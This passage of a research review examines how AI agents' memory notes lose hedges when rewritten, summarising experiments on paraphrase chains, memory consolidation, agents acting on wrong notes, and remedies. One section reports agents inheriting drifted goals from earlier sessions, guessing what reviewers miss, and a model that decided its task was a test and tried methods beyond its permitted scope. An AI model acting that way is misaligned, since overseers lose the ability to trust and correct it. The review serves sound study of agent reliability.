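| Loss and re-hedging ($u=0.2$, $d=0.3$) | 39 | 42 | 52 |
| Fragile hedges ($g=0.4$, $v=0.5$) | 39 | 100 | 72 |

Re-hedging leaves fewer guesses stated without a hedge than one-way loss does, 39 per cent against 67. But it makes the notes almost useless as a guide to what the agent tested, because tested claims and guesses are now stated flatly about equally often. Under one-way loss, a surviving "probably" still always marks a guess. With fragile hedges, the share of flat guesses is the same as with re-hedging, but the notes keep the most information. The process that real models follow therefore matters even where the curves are identical.

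### Chains of five paraphrases

Belem and colleagues had each of five models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds. A judge compared every version with the original sentence. Earlier experiments with repeated rewriting had tracked changes in tone, length and factual content, but not certainty.

For research findings, the shares of sentences that sounded surer and less sure than the source both jumped at the first paraphrase and then stayed roughly level. But for chest X-ray sentences, the share that sounded surer kept rising through the fifth paraphrase, by a further 13 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. The share that sounded less sure stayed flat, at under 15 per cent for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

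Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20 per cent of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. The loss does accumulate, then, but one-way loss at a constant 20 per cent would have reached 67. Several other versions of the model end at the right place:

- With re-hedging, $u = 0.2$ and $d = 0.28$ give 40 per cent.
- With fragile hedges, the same result needs 42 per cent of the sentences to be fragile, with a 48 per cent chance of loss at each paraphrase.
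- If the loss rate drops after the first paraphrase, from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent of the remaining sentences each time, the total again reaches 40. This could happen if a model changes somebody else's sentence more than it changes its own.

Re-hedging alone is an unlikely explanation, given other results in the same study. In a single paraphrase, Haiku made only about 9 per cent of X-ray sentences sound less sure. If it restored doubt to inflated sentences at that rate, 57 per cent of sentences would have been inflated after five rounds. Most models lowered the certainty of fewer than 16 per cent of the surest X-ray sentences, and even with a $d$ of 0.16, 50 per cent would have been inflated after five rounds. However, a sentence that has just lost its hedge may be easier to soften than one that never had one, for example because the model recognises the cautious style of X-ray reports.

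A simpler explanation is that the apparent limit may come from the mix of sentences in the sample. Belem and colleagues chose only half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording, and the other half had little hedging to lose. If all of Haiku's inflation fell on the hedged half, it inflated 40 per cent of those sentences at the first paraphrase and 80 per cent by the fifth. If each paraphrase had inflated 40 per cent of the sentences that were still hedged, and no hedges were restored, 92 per cent of the hedged half would have been inflated by the fifth. That is 46 per cent of the whole set, which is not far from the 40 per cent observed. The assumption is extreme, because models sometimes make confident sentences sound surer too. But nearly all of the unchecked guesses that an agent marks as such are hedged, so more than 40 per cent of them could be inflated by the fifth paraphrase.

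Re-hedging is again a strained explanation for the plateau in research findings. On average across the models, 26.7 per cent of findings sounded surer after one paraphrase. For the share to level off immediately, $u + d$ would have to be close to 1, so models would have to restore doubt to nearly three quarters of the inflated sentences each time. They lowered the certainty of the surest findings in only 20 to 50 per cent of cases. A rate of 20 per cent would have raised the inflated share from 27 to 55 per cent over five rounds, although a rate of 50 per cent would have raised it only to 35 per cent, which could look like a plateau. A more natural explanation is that the first paraphrase puts a finding into the model's usual wording and later ones mostly leave that wording alone.

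The shape of the X-ray curve slightly favors the version with a lower but steady loss rate. Under that version, inflation would still be rising by about 4.5 percentage points a round by the fifth paraphrase, compared with only about 1.5 under the re-hedging and fragile-hedge versions fitted above. Belem and colleagues describe inflation as still climbing at that point. This is weak evidence, because each curve has only five points and the judge is noisy.

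Tracking individual sentences through the repeated rewrites would distinguish between the explanations. If models restore hedges, many sentences should alternate between sounding surer than the source and matching it. If only some hedges are easily lost, a sentence that has become surer should stay that way. Belem and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could repeat the rewrites and count the reversals.

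Two features of the measurement complicate any fit. First, the judge records whether each version sounds surer than the source, so a sentence that moves from "suggests" to "indicates" in round one and to "proves" in round four counts as inflated throughout. The share of inflated sentences can therefore level off while those sentences keep getting firmer. Second, Belem and colleagues validated the judge on single rewrites that made the same claim as their source, and by the fifth paraphrase the claim may have changed.

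It is unclear whether an agent's notes behave more like the research findings or the X-ray sentences. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words in the X-ray sentences and 1.54 in the research findings. They suggest, without claiming to have established it, that more hedges give a model more chances to weaken them a little at a time. An account of a half-diagnosed build failure, full of "might" and "possibly", probably resembles the X-ray text more. But few guesses may last through five rewrites, since most of the unsupported entries that Min and Chen tracked had disappeared by the next compaction. The guesses most exposed to repeated loss are those an agent keeps carrying forward because they seem important.

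### Repeated consolidation and accuracy

Consolidation changes more than wording, because the model keeps revising its general lessons as more episodes arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this revision often improves an agent's performance at first and then harms it.

Their clearest test used 19 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54 per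 cent as the share it failed, but the detailed results put the failures at about 47 per cent.)

A model will tend to score lower on a second attempt at puzzles it has already solved, because some of its first successes were lucky. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5 per cent with no memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten. The standard deviation was about five points, so the first pass made no clear difference, but the later ones did. For research findings, by contrast, nearly all the change came at the first rewrite.

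More capable agents followed a similar curve. Zhang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent full control over its own memory, so it could inspect, revise and delete entries, and ran it with four models at their highest reasoning settings. The table gives accuracy on the puzzles in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
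| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four declined from their peak by 10 to 22 points, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it. Good initial notes did not prevent a decline. When GPT-5.4 wrote the first lessons for a set of household tasks and the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept updating them, performance fell for all three models that used the notes.

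These experiments show that errors in notes can accumulate when a model keeps rewriting them, but not whether the notes also express more certainty. The input was correct solutions, which contained no doubt for the model to lose, and the researchers scored whether the agent solved the task, not how sure the lessons sounded. Lessons could become less accurate without being worded more firmly.

One cause that Zhang and colleagues identify is closely related to lost hedges, though. Consolidation removed the conditions under which lessons applied, and the resulting overgeneral rules interfered with neighbouring tasks. In the running example, "when the compiler version changes, clear the cache" might become "when the build fails, clear the cache". A condition and a hedge both limit a claim, and a model writing a short rule may drop either as unnecessary. The researchers also found that models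 grouped together episodes with no common structure, and fitted their lessons too closely to a narrow run of similar tasks.

A lesson drawn from a correct solution is still an inference, because the model has to guess which feature of the solution will matter next time. Results from the one-pass version of the experiment suggest that such guesses do less damage while the model can still see all the evidence. In the step-by-step version, the model builds on its earlier lessons, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that early abstractions anchor later ones. This is consistent with the argument about summaries, since a model that sees only an old lesson can't tell which parts of it the evidence supported. Researchers could connect the two kinds of loss by scoring each lesson for expressed certainty and correctness after every update. If the wording of wrong lessons became more certain as quickly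 as that of right ones, the certainty expressed in the notes wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to delete.

### When a restated guess looks like confirmation

A rewrite can also produce extra copies of a claim. An agent might read "build probably fails because of the cache" and write in its next session log that the earlier notes point to the cache. A model that merges the two entries may then drop "probably" because they agree.

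Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the cache is to blame, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If three independent tests each gave a result three times as likely when the cache is to blame as when it is not, the odds would be multiplied by 27 and the probability would rise to about 98 per cent. Restating the original guess three times adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 60 per cent.

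*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) tests this problem with synthetic records from several agents. Some claims had independent support, while others came from copying, a shared prompt or out-of-date information. A rule that saved claims according to how often they recurred kept every valid claim, but 59.7 per cent of what it saved should not have gone into memory. Counting distinct sources did no better, at 62.5 per cent, because different sources can depend on the same prompt or tool. The paper's own method, GovMem, checks how observations depend on one another. It reduced the figure to 4.0 per cent, but it sent 15.1 per cent of candidates to a human reviewer.

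The synthetic records were designed to contain this trap, so the gap is weak evidence of how common the trap is. On 120 candidate memories from the researchers' own project, the frequency rule saved all of them, though 44.2 per cent were unsafe to save. The checking method saved only 31 candidates, of which 3.2 per cent were unsafe, and sent 83 to review.

Human reviewers examined 133 candidate memories that researchers had picked out as high-impact from public records of coding agents at work, and judged none of them safe to save automatically. They rejected 114 and marked 19 for further review. The rejected candidates included routine test output mistaken for verification, and claims that a patch had worked when the run had failed or nobody had independent evidence of the outcome. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 58.6 per cent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were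 over whether to reject a candidate or send it for review. The candidates are closer to the cache note than most of the evidence on memory software is, since they come from agents' own accounts of their work. But the researchers had selected the riskiest candidates, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary notes would be unsafe to save.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents read a claim, restate it and save it again, which neither earlier result shows. Six agents worked for six rounds on a fictional scenario. They read their own sources and a shared memory, and proposed claims to add to that memory. A fixed rule decided which claims to admit. Afterwards a separate model answered a question using only the shared memory.

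In one set of scenarios, an agent received a false statement and a copy of it, and the admission rule required two independent sources. The rule treated near-identical texts as one source, so it caught every word-for-word copy. When the copy was reworded, the final model repeated the false claim in 68 per cent of cases. This fell to 10 per cent when the rule compared texts by whether each implied the other instead of by surface similarity. A rule with access to the true copying relations, which no real system would have, let no false claims through.

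This matters for an agent's notes because every compaction rewords what it keeps. A guess that survives several rewrites can leave several differently worded entries, and software that removes only near-duplicates will keep them all. Merging those entries could then remove a hedge that a single entry might have kept. If so, $u$ would rise as copies accumulate, and the two-state model with a constant $u$ would understate the loss in long-lived notes. No published experiment appears to have measured this.

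Li and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that the loop does harm. They repeated 60 scenarios with agents that could write to the shared memory but not read it. With Claude Opus 5 as the agents, proposed claims per scenario fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so about three quarters of the proposals depended on agents reading one another's entries. This restatement added a great deal of agreement but almost no new false claims, as 28 false claims entered memory with the loop and 27 without it. The final model repeated a false claim in 27 per cent of cases with the loop and 23 per cent without.

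The test could not have shown much more than that, because its rule admitted every claim, so agreement could not help a false one get in. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether the extra agreement would matter under rules that count support. They also scored claims on whether they were false, so their scoring would miss a false claim that was in memory from the start and became firmer with each restatement. The false claims came from the scenario's sources, not from the agents' own guesses.

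Even a perfect check for copying would let some false claims through, because independent sources can make the same mistake. The rule that was given the true copying relations still admitted a false claim in 95 per cent of cases when a second, independent source repeated it. An agent that reaches the same wrong diagnosis twice from the same misleading error message creates a similar problem, even if it never read its first note.

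### Layering in intelligence analysis

Human analysts have lost doubts in much the same way. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticised the official estimate of October 2002 for "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments without substantial new intelligence. The committee accepted that this can be a legitimate method, but not when analysts leave out the accumulated uncertainty of the earlier judgments. In its example, analysts took the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of activity involving chemical or biological weapons. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment then provided most of the case that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500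 metric tons of chemical agent, much of it added in the previous year. If each of those three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being sound (an invented figure), the whole chain would have had about a 34 per cent chance. The estimate did not make clear that one judgment rested on another, so its readers had no reason to multiply the probabilities. The doubts were lost because the analysts drew new conclusions from old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, not because they repeatedly paraphrased a hedged sentence. An agent does the same if it reads "build fails because of the cache" and then records that the script for clearing old cache files must be broken.

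## What agents do with a note that has lost its hedge

A missing hedge does harm only if the agent would have acted differently with it. An agent that reads "build fails because of the cache" might rerun the failing step first, in which case the missing "probably" wastes a minute. In experiments from 2026, agents mostly acted on flat assertions as they stood, but many held back when the same claims were hedged. The claims concerned access rights, budgets or customers' details, so applying the results to an agent's own guesses is an extrapolation.

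### One false claim in seven wordings

Kwon built an access-control agent to test how the wording of a note affects decisions. The agent compares a person's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner, from lowest to highest) with the level a resource requires. It then grants the request, denies it or escalates it, leaving the decision to somebody else. The agent's notes claimed that Alice was an admin, although she was actually a viewer. Kwon put the claim directly into the prompt, without any memory software, and ran 72 requests for each wording on each of five models. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent granted Alice access she should not have had.

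| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no source | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, from a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, from an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
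| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The source named in a flat claim made almost no difference. Only Haiku clearly discounted a flat claim that came from a user, and it accepted the other two flat wordings as readily as the other models did.

With a flat note, the agents granted every request that a real admin could make and refused only those that required an owner. The 81 per cent rate therefore reflects the mix of requests Kwon fixed in advance, not how gullible the models are, and a different mix would have given a different number for all five. When Kwon instead made one request at each of the three levels above viewer, the three models in that test granted two out of three. The models differ in the hedged rows, where the ceiling is still 81 per cent, so a rate of 40 per cent means that "probably" stopped only about half of the wrong grants.

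A bias towards granting access could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Kwon reversed the error, so that Alice really was an admin and the note called her a viewer. When the note had no hedge, all three models tested wrongly denied her access every time. When it included "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied her access every time.

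A finer comparison of ten wordings suggests that some hedges prevent wrong grants much better than others. Depending on the model, the average rate of wrong grants was 0 to 13 per cent with words such as "probably" and "might", 0 to 27 per cent with statements that nobody had verified the claim, and 27 to 54 per cent with hearsay wordings. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat claim. When explaining these grants, GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19. Among the additional models that Kwon tried, only GPT-5.4 discounted hearsay almost completely, with wrong grants at 5 per cent.

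This is fairly encouraging for an agent's own guesses, because agents tend to mark those with "probably" or "I have not checked" rather than "reportedly". If the hedge reaches the next session, a capable model will often heed it. If the hedge is lost, an agent with a single note and nothing to compare it with has no reason to doubt it. Kwon also concedes that some organisations would want access decisions to follow the stored clearance.

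### A hedge on a number

Hedges worked less well when Kwon repeated the experiment with an agent that approves expenses. The notes overstated the remaining budget, and with each of the three flat wordings every model wrongly approved 38 per cent of requests, again the highest rate possible with that mix of requests. When the note put the budget at "probably around" the same figure, GPT-4o mini and Qwen stayed at 38 per cent, while Sonnet's rate fell only to 33 per cent and Llama's to 30. Only Haiku's rate fell sharply, to 5 per cent.

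A possible reason is that "probably around" a sum sounds like a remark about precision. An agent could sensibly approve a small expense against a large budget that it knows only roughly, whereas someone who is "probably an admin" either is one or isn't. The cache guess is more like the admin case, because the cache either caused the failure or didn't. However, an agent's notes also contain uncertain numbers, such as a guess at how long a server takes to time out, and a bare "probably" may do little to make an agent cautious about those.

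The wording that worked in both tasks was a statement that nobody had checked. Agents gave wrong approvals in 0 to 5 per cent of cases when a budget figure was described as recorded but never reconciled (compared with the accounts). In the running example, the equivalent is "I have not checked". A summariser can easily drop a separate clause like this, so the hedge most useful to the reader may be one of the easiest to lose.

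### A true remark that went out of date

A flat note can mislead an agent even if it was accurate when stored. Mem0 and LangMem kept Alice's promotion on record when its revocation came up only in a later session. Kwon passed those notes to an agent running on Sonnet, which wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69 per cent) with mem0's note and 12 of 16 (75 per cent) with LangMem's. The agent made no wrong grants when the user had reported the revocation in the original conversation.

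The sample is small, and the maximum possible rate again depends on the requests. Kwon describes the original remark as hedged and argues that keeping its tentative wording in the note would prevent this failure. Mem0's note gave an approximate date for the promotion, but the agent still treated it as current, so a date alone did not prevent the failure.

Other tests also suggest that models are poor at noticing outdated memories. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later observation undermines an earlier memory without openly contradicting it. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when a user's question contained it, and struggled to see that a change in one part of a user's life should affect related memories.

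An agent's diagnosis can go out of date in the same way. For example, the cache might cause a build to fail on Monday, and a changed dependency might cause it to fail on Friday. A note that reads "build fails because of the cache" doesn't limit the diagnosis to Monday, so an agent that reads it on Friday may clear the cache and not look for another cause.

### Warnings and second opinions

Since agents discount hedged claims, a developer might leave the notes flat and attach a warning. Kwon tested a passive label on the expense agent and the access agent, describing the value as recorded earlier and unverified. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions with a flat note and with the same note labelled. The last column gives the percentage of requests that the access agent escalated when the labelled note was correct and the agent should have decided the request itself.

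| Model | Expenses, flat | Expenses, labelled | Access, flat | Access, labelled | Correct note, labelled: escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 6 | 77 | 18 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 19 | 77 | 33 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66 | 34 | 77 | 71 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66 | 66 | 77 | 77 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66 | 63 | 77 | 77 | 0 |

The two Claude models avoided most of the wrong decisions but also declined to decide in many cases where the note was right. On the access task, Qwen ignored the label whether the note was right or wrong. The models ranked differently in a separate test with notes that mem0 had written. There the label cut wrong grants from 72 per cent to between 28 and 52 per cent, and Sonnet, which does best on wrong notes in the table, did worst.

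Kwon suggests that models can ignore a label beside a claim that still sounds confident, but have to process a doubt that is part of the claim. The data only partly support this. The sentence "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified" also adds the doubt after an unhedged claim, yet the three models tested on it made wrong grants in only 0 to 15 per cent of cases. The wording and placement of a warning matter, but the experiments don't show which feature makes the difference.

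A direct order had a much stronger effect. When the note included a statement that the value was known to be unreliable and an order to escalate any decision that depended on it, wrong decisions fell to zero or close to it on every model. But the agents also escalated every request when the note was correct. The order gave them no way to tell which notes were wrong, so it prevented errors only by stopping the agents from making those decisions themselves.

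The agents could tell good notes from bad ones once they had something to check them against. Kwon added an authoritative staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance, and three models then decided every request correctly without escalating any. Even a flat note with no warning did no harm when the directory contradicted it. The directory was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do when two fallible sources disagree.

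A coding agent can often check a note against a second source by running the build again with a clean cache. But unlike the access agent, which already had the directory in front of it, a coding agent has to decide to run the test. A note without its hedge gives it less reason to do so.

### Memories stripped of their source

The access and expense agents faced a handful of hand-written situations. Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test of agents' actions, using the 350 pairs of claims in AuthMem-Bench. Each claim came with a later customer-service task that left out a detail the agent could get only from the claim in its memory. The agent should act on the claim if the user had stated it, but not if it came from a third party or another source that could not speak for the user.

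The researchers gave seven models the memory directly. When the memory contained the claim without its source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3 per cent of cases on average and the required one in 49.4 per cent. The design makes similar rates almost inevitable, since a claim without its source reads the same whoever made it. The rates are near 50 per cent rather than 100 because an action counted only if the agent called the right tool with every detail correct. So the agents acted on unauthorised claims about as often as they were able to carry out the task.

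Keeping the source in the text helped only a little. Forbidden actions fell to 40.5 per cent and required ones rose to 53.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, with forbidden actions falling from 38.6 to 22.6 per cent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed, from 52.0 to 48.3. This fits the finding from the access agent that models mostly disregard who made a claim. A general warning that memories might be distorted or unreliable cut both kinds of action to about 26 per cent. Like the order to distrust, it made the agents less willing to act but no better at telling required actions from forbidden ones. Storing the source in a separate labelled field worked far better.

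The 50.3 per cent rate applies only when the misleading memory exists. When Zhan and colleagues ran the whole process, with Gemini 3.1 Pro both writing the memories and acting on them, the agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases, or 16.9 per cent. Gemini had stored only 139 of the claims, and among those the rate was 42.4 per cent. A developer's risk from misleading notes therefore depends both on how often the software stores a doubtful claim and on how readily the agent acts on it.

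### When a wrong note is worse than none

An agent with a wrong note about a failed build may do worse than an agent with no note, which will investigate from the beginning. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Kwon compared the two situations using problems with a single right answer. In one, a model adds up a bill for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, but it has read a note that gives the pens subtotal as $27, so it gets $55 instead of $46. A new session then receives a note that omits the list of items and either includes the wrong total or gives no total. In both cases, the user tells the model that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the correct total.

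Neither session has enough information to answer, so the right response is to decline. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined when the note was empty. When the note contained the old, wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17 per cent of cases and Grok in 57 per cent, and all of Grok's wrong answers repeated that total. Across eight models, the wrong note increased wrong answers for four and made no difference for the other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

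The four previously unaffected models entered the old wrong total in 72 to 100 per cent of cases when the answer had to go into a compulsory numeric field, as it often does when an agent calls a tool. With an empty note they sometimes invented a number, but it never matched the old one. Kwon found a similar effect in a customer-service benchmark. GPT-5.4 always handed the case to a human when it could, but made the wrong exchange in 79 per cent of cases when that option was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 made the wrong exchange in only 4 per cent of cases without the option, and refused outright in at least three quarters.

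In a test with real booking dialogues, the note contained a wrong time. Opus 4.8 described that time as unverified in its text in every case, but in 49 per cent of cases it still put the time on the answer line. A program that reads only that line would pass on the time without the hedge, so the hedge can be lost at the last step even when nothing rewrites the model's text.

The conclusion that a lossy memory is worse than an empty one applies only to wrong notes, and most notes are correct. In Min and Chen's labelled sample of compaction summaries, about nine in ten entries without a source were correct, so an agent that discarded them all would lose a lot of useful work. The experiment behind that conclusion also made the correction unusually clear, since the user told the model exactly where the mistake was.

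A note should contain what a later reader would need to work out the answer again. When the note listed the items instead of the total, within the same length limit, Llama and Grok both recovered the right answer in at least 99 per cent of cases. For the failed build, a short record of the error message and the steps already tried would be more useful than a diagnosis alone. The missing "probably" would also matter less, because the reader could see that nobody had tested the cache.

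### The cost on long tasks

Frequent compaction mostly didn't lower agents' scores on long tasks in the October 2026 study *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. It ought to have lowered them if agents followed bad notes as readily in ordinary work as in these experiments. The study varied how much text an agent could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times in an average run, and at the highest setting they and Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about twice at most. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. On PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its score hardly changed on a benchmark that involves rebuilding software from scratch.

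GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the software deleted the model's reasoning before the summariser saw the history, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. An agent is most likely to write doubts such as "I have not checked" in its reasoning, but the reasoning also contains plans and partial results, so the loss of hedges may not have caused the drop. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs of each, and did not measure how sure the summaries sounded or whether they kept the agent's doubts.

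The researchers attribute the flat scores to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work remains in files that it can reread after each compaction. The agent can't recover anything that existed only in the conversation. The software-building task had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but more than a third of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

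A doubt about the cache falls between these two groups. Like a rule, the word "probably" exists only in the conversation, but the agent can test the diagnosis by running the build again. A coding agent that follows the wrong diagnosis will usually see the build fail a second time, which gives it a reason to doubt the diagnosis even though the note has no hedge.

The stakes of the action matter as well. Suppose that acting on a claim gains $b$ if the claim is true and loses $c$ if it is false, and that the claim has probability $p$. Acting is worthwhile when

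$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Clearing the cache is worth trying at any probability above about 3 per cent if it would save an hour when the diagnosis is right and waste two minutes when it is wrong. An agent that is 60 per cent sure should therefore clear it, and so should one that wrongly believes it is certain. The missing hedge matters only if the fix fails and the agent has to decide whether to look for another cause. If wrongly granting access does twenty times as much harm as rightly granting it does good, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. An agent that is 60 per cent sure should then escalate, but one that has lost the hedge would grant access. Long benchmarks probably consist mostly of decisions like clearing a cache, so their scores are weak evidence of how agents handle decisions like granting access.

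### Notes about the agent's own aims and overseers

Agents also guess what they are supposed to achieve and how their supervisors behave. An agent might write "the user may care more about speed than about the tests" or "the reviewer probably reads only the summary". If the notes drop "may" and "probably", the next session starts with a settled view of its priorities and of what its reviewer will miss. No published experiment appears to have compared how agents act on such notes with and without the hedge. The claim that agents would act more readily on the unhedged notes is an inference from the experiments on clearances and budgets.

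Some evidence suggests that agents adopt aims they find in earlier text. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that agents with no harmful goal of their own sometimes carried out one that an earlier session had left in memory. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their instruction to maximise profits when pressured to abandon it. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often strayed too and did not correct course. A history of another agent's actions differs from a one-line note, but both present a changed aim as the current one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this kind of drift among the risks of memory that software keeps rewriting, though it argues this conceptually and does not test it.

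An agent's training may limit how much a note influences it. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. A guess stored as fact might therefore have the most effect when it agrees with what the model already favours. A note that the user "wants security fixes first" could override a plain instruction more easily than a note that the user "doesn't mind about security". The study covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety.

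The guess about overseers that researchers have studied most closely is that a task is really a test. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for different employees had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. A judge model found signs of this suspicion in 140 of 350 cases, but the suspicion did not change whether the agents deceived anyone. By contrast, one model in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) concluded that its task was artificial and then tried methods outside its permitted scope, though the researchers doubt that such beliefs were the main cause of the behaviour they saw. In both studies the agents formed the belief and acted within a single session, so neither shows what happens when an agent in a later session reads "this is a test" as a fact, without the reasons for thinking so.

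An agent may also be slow to doubt a guess because the guess is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate an action more favourably when it appears in the conversation as their own, especially when they have just generated it. A note from an earlier session usually arrives as prompt text, not as the model's own turn, which may weaken the effect. The bias could matter more during compaction, when the model judges its own recent turns and decides how firmly to state their conclusions.

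The access agent recovered because it had a second source to check, but only some of these notes have one. An agent that reads a wrong note about its aims can compare it with the operator's instructions, which most software sends with every call, though these rarely settle whether the user would give up tests for speed. An agent that reads a note about what a reviewer reads can usually check it only by asking the reviewer, and a note without a hedge gives the agent no reason to ask.

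## Trials of ways to keep the hedge

A warning on a note that has lost its hedge, or a second source to check the note against, helps only after the loss. Researchers have also tried to prevent the loss when a model writes the note, by changing the model's instructions, the form in which it records doubt, the checks a note must pass, and what the memory stores besides the note. Nearly all these trials used claims from users, tools or documents, and most covered a single rewrite. A remedy that succeeds in a trial may still fail to protect an agent's own guess about the cache, which has no outside source to check against and may go through many rewrites.

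### Asking the model to keep the certainty

The simplest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Belem and colleagues tested three on research findings, adding them one at a time: to keep the meaning intact, to add no unsupported content, and not to shift the certainty of the original. Together they cut the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent, averaged over the models. In news rewrites the share fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent.

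The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty by similar proportions, so rises remained more common. Adding the third made rises and falls about equally common. With the plain prompt, 26.7 per cent of paraphrases sounded surer than the source, compared with 24.6 per cent with the first two instructions and 19.4 per cent with all three. Belem and colleagues did not test the third instruction alone.

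Balanced errors are better on average, but an agent acts on individual notes. If one note makes a guess too firm and another makes a tested result too doubtful, the agent may skip a test it needs and repeat one it has already run.

With all three instructions, about one paraphrase in five still sounded surer than its source. If hedges were lost at a constant rate and never restored, 79 per cent of sentences would sound surer after five rewrites with the plain prompt, and 66 per cent with the instructions. Belem and colleagues did not try the instructions in their chains of five paraphrases, or on the X-ray sentences, where inflation kept rising. They suggest showing models examples of faithful rewrites, rejecting unfaithful ones automatically, or training models to avoid shifts in certainty, but tested none of these.

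Zhan and colleagues tested two more specific variants of their minimal memory-writing prompt, which has no rules about sources. The first marked the passage with the key claim and required the model to keep it. The second also required the model to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty, whether the claim was a report or a suggestion, and whether the user had endorsed it. The figures are percentages, averaged over seven models.

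| Prompt | User's own claims kept | Other sources' claims kept | Upgraded, of all from other sources | Upgraded, of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58.0 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 85 |
| Key passage marked | 98.2 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 67 |
| Marked, with source and uncertainty | 98.6 | 82.5 | 9.9 | 12 |

The added instruction removed more than four fifths of the upgrades that occurred with the mark alone, and the models stored about as many claims as before.

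This result may overstate how well the instruction works. The LangMem prompt also includes an instruction to caveat uncertain information, yet models given that prompt upgraded 47 per cent of the claims they kept. Part of the difference may come from the mark, which showed the model which passage to be careful with. Zhan and colleagues did not test the instruction without the mark. An agent condensing a long session has no mark, so it would first have to notice that its remark about the cache was a guess. The judge also accepted entries that kept only the source, so the 9.9 per cent does not show how often words such as "probably" survived.

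### Giving the doubt a field of its own

A developer can also change where the doubt goes in the note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared putting a doubt in a labelled field with putting the same doubt in brackets after the claim.

The idea came from a pilot with ten sessions, in which a model wrote working notes from a conversation and then compressed them into stored memories. Whenever an automatic checker found that a note had lost a qualification, Kwon had the model put it back. The repairs, made in eight notes, used 23.4 per cent more input tokens, but none of the final memories improved by the checker's score. The model had often restored the doubt in brackets, as in "(per informal report)", and the compression step removed it again. Kwon then read the notes by hand and found that the doubt had survived in three of the four notes that had it on a labelled line and in none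 of the four that had it in brackets.

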